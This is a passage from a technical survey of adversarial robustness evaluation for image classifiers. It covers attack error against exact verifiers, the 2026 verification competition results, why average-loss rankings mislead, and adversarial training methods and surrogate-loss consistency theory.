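Tjeng and colleagues provide the corresponding test for fixed-budget attacks. On five MNIST networks, their verifier determined whether any perturbation within the budget could flip each of the 10,000 test images, giving exact robust accuracy in ℓ∞. The last column shows the missed flips as a share of all correctly classified images that can be flipped within the budget.

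| Network | Budget ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Missed flips | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 | 11% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 71 | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 | 43% |

PGD's error was only 0.27 percentage points, but this means it missed about one in nine of the flips it was looking for. At ε = 0.4 it missed more than two in five. The verifier found a flip for every image on which PGD had found one. Each convolutional network in the table was trained for its own budget, so the share of misses could have risen because of the larger ball, the different network or both.

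Tjeng and colleagues grouped the images by r and found that PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded when r was small, but its success rate fell sharply as r approached ε. They attribute this to the share of starting points that lead to a flip. When the nearest flip is close to the original image, flips usually fill a large part of the ball and many starts lead to them, whereas only a few starts may do so when the nearest flip is just inside the edge. Distance isn't the only factor, because success rates at the same r were also lower for networks trained for larger budgets.

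This pattern shows how a small error in distance can become a large error in the number of flips. At a budget of 0.1, an attack that always returns perturbations 12% longer than necessary would miss every image with r between 0.089 and 0.1. If many images fall in that range, the estimate of robust accuracy will be much too high. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose nearest flips lie just within the tested budget. Any extra computation should therefore go to images that the attack fails to flip at ε but flips slightly above it.

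The exact counts don't separate the objective gap from the solver gap. To separate them, the evaluator would have to compare the loss at each missed flip with the highest loss PGD reached, as in the two-run test described earlier.

### What verifiers can settle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. The best measure is an annual competition that runs all entrants on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. One set of tasks, on aircraft collision avoidance, uses networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. When Reluplex's developers first worked on these tasks, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

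Verification tools can now settle many, but not all, inputs to image classifiers of moderate size. One benchmark uses two CIFAR-100 networks, the larger of which is almost a standard ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of 200 images within 100 seconds each, proving 127 labels safe and finding flips for the other 33. The benchmark leaves out images that a simple bound can verify, so the tool would probably settle a larger share of a random test set. But the developers trained these networks using a verification method, and an ordinary ResNet-18 is likely to be harder to verify.

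The competition report also describes a test of six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes. All six were trained to make proofs easier. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 images unsettled, or about 5%. The share varied widely between networks, as these three CIFAR-10 examples show.

| Network | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Unsettled | Range for robust accuracy |
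|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The ranges for the two networks at 2/255 overlap, so they don't show which network is more robust, although the verifier proves more images safe for the narrower network. A strong attack on the unsettled images could lower the upper ends of the ranges, and more verification time could raise the lower ends.

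Large networks in the competition have easier tasks. Some tasks for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have just two or three layers and a budget of 1/255. An evaluator should still expect to rely mainly on attacks for a large classifier with ordinary training and a budget of 8/255 on every pixel.

Verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, includes flips that PGD struggles to find, to catch tools that wrongly declare the label safe. Checking a claim that no flip exists requires a proof that a second program can read. The organisers list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

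Rounding causes a further problem near the boundary. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs and re-ran it on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to overrule another tool's proof. An input with a margin that small may get different labels on different computers.

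## What the gap does to model comparisons and to training

An attack gives the highest loss it reached on each test image and whether the label flipped. To compare two models, an evaluator could average the losses or count the flips. Averaging can rank the models in the wrong order even if the attacker finds the exact maximum every time, although it uses more information from each image.

### Ranking models by average loss

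Le and colleagues asked which losses always rank models correctly. For each model, take the highest loss within the budget on each test image and average it over the test set. They prove that this average orders every pair of models by robust error (the share of images that some perturbation within the budget can flip), on every test set and at every budget, if and only if the loss has the form

L = a·(error) + b_y

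Here the error is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, a is a positive constant, and b_y is a constant for each true label y. The theorem also covers attackers who may perturb some images more than others, as long as they stay within a limit for the whole test set.

Invented numbers show why nothing else works. Suppose a loss is 0.1 for a confident correct answer, 0.5 for a hesitant correct answer and 2 for a wrong one. A model that is wrong on 10 of 100 images and confidently correct on the rest averages 0.29. A model that is right on all 100 but always hesitant averages 0.5, so it looks worse than the less accurate model. To prevent this, the loss must be the same for all correct answers. It must also be the same for all wrong answers. If correct answers have a loss of 0 and wrong answers have a loss of either 1 or 3, a model with 60 errors of the first kind averages 0.6, while a model with 40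 of the second kind averages 1.2 and looks worse despite making fewer errors. For the same reason, an error on one label can't add more to the loss than an error on another. The constants b_y don't affect the comparison, because both models are tested on the same images with the same labels.

Like the label, a loss of this form provides no useful gradient for an attack. Any loss that can guide a gradient search from a correctly classified image will therefore misrank some pair of models.

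At any budget, Le and colleagues can construct a test set and two models such that the model with close to zero robust accuracy has a lower average loss than the one with 100% robust accuracy. Their second theorem proves this for cross-entropy, the margin and the logit ratio, among other losses. The worse model is very confident on a few images and only just wrong on the rest, as in the following example with two classes and 100 images.

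| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest margin on each of 99 images | 0.001 | −0.01 |
| Highest margin on the remaining image | −10 | −0.01 |
| Average highest margin | −0.099 | −0.010 |
| Average highest cross-entropy | 0.687 | 0.688 |
| Robust accuracy | 1% | 100% |

Model A looks better on both averages, although an attacker can flip 99 of its 100 labels and none of model B's. With more classes, cross-entropy can misrank models by a much larger margin. In the earlier illustration with 1000 classes, the correct prediction had a cross-entropy of 6.81 and the wrong one 0.69. A model that gave the first output on every image would always be right, but its cross-entropy would be far higher than that of a model that always gave the second and was always wrong.

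The failure of the margin is consistent with the earlier result that exactly maximising it finds a flip whenever the ball contains one, because that result concerns one image and one model and uses only the sign of the highest margin. An average also depends on the sizes of the margins, so the −10 on one image outweighs 99 small positive values. The sizes in turn depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying model B's logits by 20 doesn't change its label on any input, but it lowers the average margin to −0.2 and puts model B ahead.

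Le and colleagues looked for reversals among real networks by comparing one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other models. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because they took the worst case of each measure over a small set of candidate points for each image. They found those points by searching for nearby label changes, and searching for high cross-entropy instead might have changed the losses and perhaps their order.

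For each of the eight pairs, Le and colleagues also produced a complete reversal with a test set of one unaltered image. One model misclassified the image and the other classified it and all of its candidate perturbations correctly, yet the first had the lower cross-entropy. The researchers chose the images for this property, so the examples show that trained networks can produce such reversals but not how often they do.

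Evaluators should therefore compare models by counting flips, using the same strong attacks on every model. In Le and colleagues' results for three CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, Auto-PGD with the logit ratio left one model at 68.89%, ahead of the others at 68.66% and 68.25%. With cross-entropy, the same model ranked last at 67.08%, while the other two stayed above 70%. For each image, evaluators should count a flip found by any of the attacks, since a missed flip on one model can change the ranking as much as a bad loss can.

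### Why cross-entropy suits the defender

Adversarial training repeatedly perturbs each training image with an attack and then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Lowering the highest loss in the ball limits how many images can have a flip, but raising the loss doesn't guarantee an attacker a flip. If the highest cross-entropy in the ball averages 0.07 over the training images, at most about 10% of them can have a flip, because each image with a flip contributes at least log 2, or about 0.693, to the total. Once the average reaches log 2, the bound allows every image to have a flip.

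Training on perturbations that maximise cross-entropy gives some guarantee of robustness if the attacker finds the exact maximum, although Robey and colleagues argue that it gives none. The highest cross-entropy in the ball is at least as high as the cross-entropy at any flip, so it bounds the robust error from above even if the maximiser is not a flip.

Robey and colleagues' alternative gives a tighter bound. The attacker maximises the margin, and the trainer lowers the cross-entropy at the resulting input. In their three-class example at ε = 0.8, the trainer would lower a loss of 0.920 at an input where the label flips, instead of 0.970 at the loss maximiser, where the label stays the same. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker and the trainer no longer optimise the same quantity.

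Neither bound survives a weak attacker, as the networks trained on FGSM examples show.

### BETA training and robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues built a training method that runs their BETA attack on each training image and lowers the cross-entropy at the perturbation it finds. They hoped to prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. Stopping early and keeping the checkpoint that does best on separate validation images can reduce this drop in accuracy.

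The table compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and with ten-step BETA, both using a perturbation budget of 8/255. It gives the percentage of test images classified correctly without an attack and under each of four attacks.

| Training and checkpoint | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best | 83.71 | 46.74 | 45.91 | 43.64 | 44.36 |
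| PGD, last | 83.21 | 39.90 | 39.45 | 40.21 | 42.62 |
| BETA, best | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.22 | 44.54 | 44.32 |
| BETA, last | 85.30 | 45.39 | 45.00 | 44.36 | 44.12 |

At the last checkpoint, BETA training leads PGD training by 5.5 points under ten-step PGD but only 1.5 under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD is usually the stronger attack, but on the last PGD-trained checkpoint it left accuracy 3.2 points higher than 40-step PGD did, so it must have missed label flips that PGD found. A fairer comparison uses the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks. By that measure, accuracy fell from 43.64% to 39.45% between the two checkpoints with PGD training, but only from 44.32% to 44.12% with BETA training.

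BETA training avoided most of the overfitting in this experiment. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate in the attack, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because BETA training both changes the attacker's loss and runs nine searches per image instead of one. To separate the two effects, they would need to train one network with nine cross-entropy searches per image and another with a single margin search. The timing is also hard to explain that way, because the objective gap exists from the first epoch but the decline begins only after the learning rate drops.

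With early stopping, BETA training improves little on PGD training. Their best checkpoints are almost equally accurate under Auto-PGD, though the BETA network classifies 1.7 points more of the unaltered images correctly. With nine wrong classes, BETA training needs about nine times as many attack gradients. More search also seems to increase robustness but reduce accuracy on unaltered images. At the last checkpoint, going from 5 to 20 attack steps raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 41.02% to 45.25%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.67% to 81.72%.

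Mianjy and Arora also used a different loss for the attacker, a "reflected" cross-entropy, when training two-class networks. With two classes, an exact attacker would find the same perturbation with either loss, so any benefit would have to come from how the loss affects an inexact attacker's search.

### Training on the nearest flip or a bare flip

A fixed budget allows the same size of perturbation for an image 1/255 from the boundary as for one 7/255 away. Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training instead gives each image its own budget by training on the nearest point where its label changes. "Margin" here means the distance to the boundary, r, not the difference between logits.

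The reason for choosing the nearest flip is that the network's parameters affect r through the logits at that one point. Let θ be one parameter. If the nearest flip is unique and the margin m is smooth there, then

dr/dθ = −(∂m/∂θ) / ‖∇m‖*

where ∇m is the margin's gradient with respect to the input, and ‖∇m‖* is its size, measured as in FMN's linear estimate. Lowering the margin at the nearest flip therefore pushes the boundary away from the image. In the linear example from the first section, r is 0.28 in ℓ2 and the margin's gradient has length 5. Lowering class 2's logit by 0.1 everywhere raises r by 0.1/5, to 0.30.

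The method depends on a good minimum-norm search during training. With a poor search, the network can collapse, as one did when Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained it with a single DeepFool step.

Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the fixed budget but stops PGD at the first flip or a few steps later, to get flips with a low loss. In the 100-step PGD run traced earlier, it would use the flip at the first step, while ordinary PGD training would use the unflipped input at the end. It aims to lose less ordinary accuracy, on the view that examples far beyond the boundary make training needlessly hard. Kim and colleagues' repair for FGSM training is similar in that it uses the shortest step that changes the network's label.

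Training on a bare flip doesn't weaken the trainer's guarantee, which needs only an attack that returns some flip whenever the ball contains one.

### What perfect training would achieve

Suppose training has unlimited data, can produce any classifier and uses an exact attacker. It drives the average worst-case loss down to its lowest possible value. If robust error always falls to its lowest possible value too, the loss is adversarially consistent for that data distribution. The known results mostly concern two classes, where the classifier gives each input a score f and predicts +1 when f is positive and −1 otherwise. The loss is φ(f) for inputs of class +1 and φ(−f) for the others. For two-class cross-entropy, φ(f) = log(1 + e^−f).

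Most common convex losses are consistent when there is no attacker, but no convex loss is consistent for every distribution when there is one. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes a counterexample in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier can achieve by always predicting the same class. A classifier that scores 0.01 everywhere except at the exact centre, where it scores −0.01, has a robust error of 100%. An attacker can move any +1 input to the centre, where it is misclassified, and −1 inputs are already misclassified almost everywhere. Yet the average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above the lowest possible value of 0.693. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches its minimum while the error stays at 100%.

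With only two classes, cross-entropy and the margin have the same maximiser, so the attacker's choice of loss doesn't cause this failure. BETA training would therefore fail on the same example. As in the ranking example, a classifier that is slightly wrong on every input has barely higher loss than one that gives both classes equal probability.

A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when some score α satisfies

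½(φ(α) + φ(−α)) < φ(0)

When the two classes are equally likely, such a loss is lower on average if the network commits to one of them than if it stays undecided. Convex losses can't satisfy the condition, because their average of φ at α and −α is never below φ(0). The loss min(1, max(0, 1 − f/ρ)), where ρ is a positive constant, does satisfy it. At α = ρ its average is 0.5, while φ(0) is 1. But this loss is flat for all negative scores, so it provides no gradient on inputs that the network gets wrong.

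The counterexample is unusual, and convex losses work for many distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, if the data have a probability density, the common convex losses are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique. "Essentially unique" means that the best classifiers differ only on inputs that can take either label, in any combination, without raising the robust error. The counterexample fails this condition because always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are both optimal, but predicting +1 on some inputs and −1 on others is not.

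If the two classes follow one-dimensional Gaussian distributions with equal variances and means 2 apart, convex losses are consistent for budgets below 1 and inconsistent for budgets of 1 or more. If the means are equal and the variances differ, convex losses are consistent at every budget. Frank also cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. General conditions for uniqueness remain an open problem, especially in more than one dimension, so trainers can't yet use the theorem to determine whether image data qualify.

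Real training stops short of the minimum, so the trainer also needs to know how much robust error can remain when the excess loss is small. Frank gives bounds for several cases. If some classifier has no robust error, the excess error is at most the excess loss divided by φ(0). For cross-entropy, this is the earlier guarantee that a loss of 0.07 means at most 10% error.

When the classes overlap, the bound depends on how evenly they mix after the best possible attack. If one class has a probability of at least 75% at every attacked input, the excess error for cross-entropy is at most about 20 times the excess loss. A loss 0.01 above the minimum could therefore allow 20 percentage points of excess error. Frank notes that the constants may be larger than necessary.

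The bound weakens further as the best attack makes the classes harder to tell apart. In the equal-variance Gaussian case, when the means are close together relative to the spread, the best attack moves each class a distance ε towards the other. If the means start 1 apart, the attack leaves them 0.8 apart at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 apart at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the means meet, consistency no longer holds, and the bound fails completely.

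*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute a lower limit on the worst-case cross-entropy that any classifier could reach on a given dataset with more than two classes. A trainer can compare a network's loss with this limit to see how much the network might still improve. Converting that difference into a number of avoidable flips would require a multiclass version of Frank's bounds.
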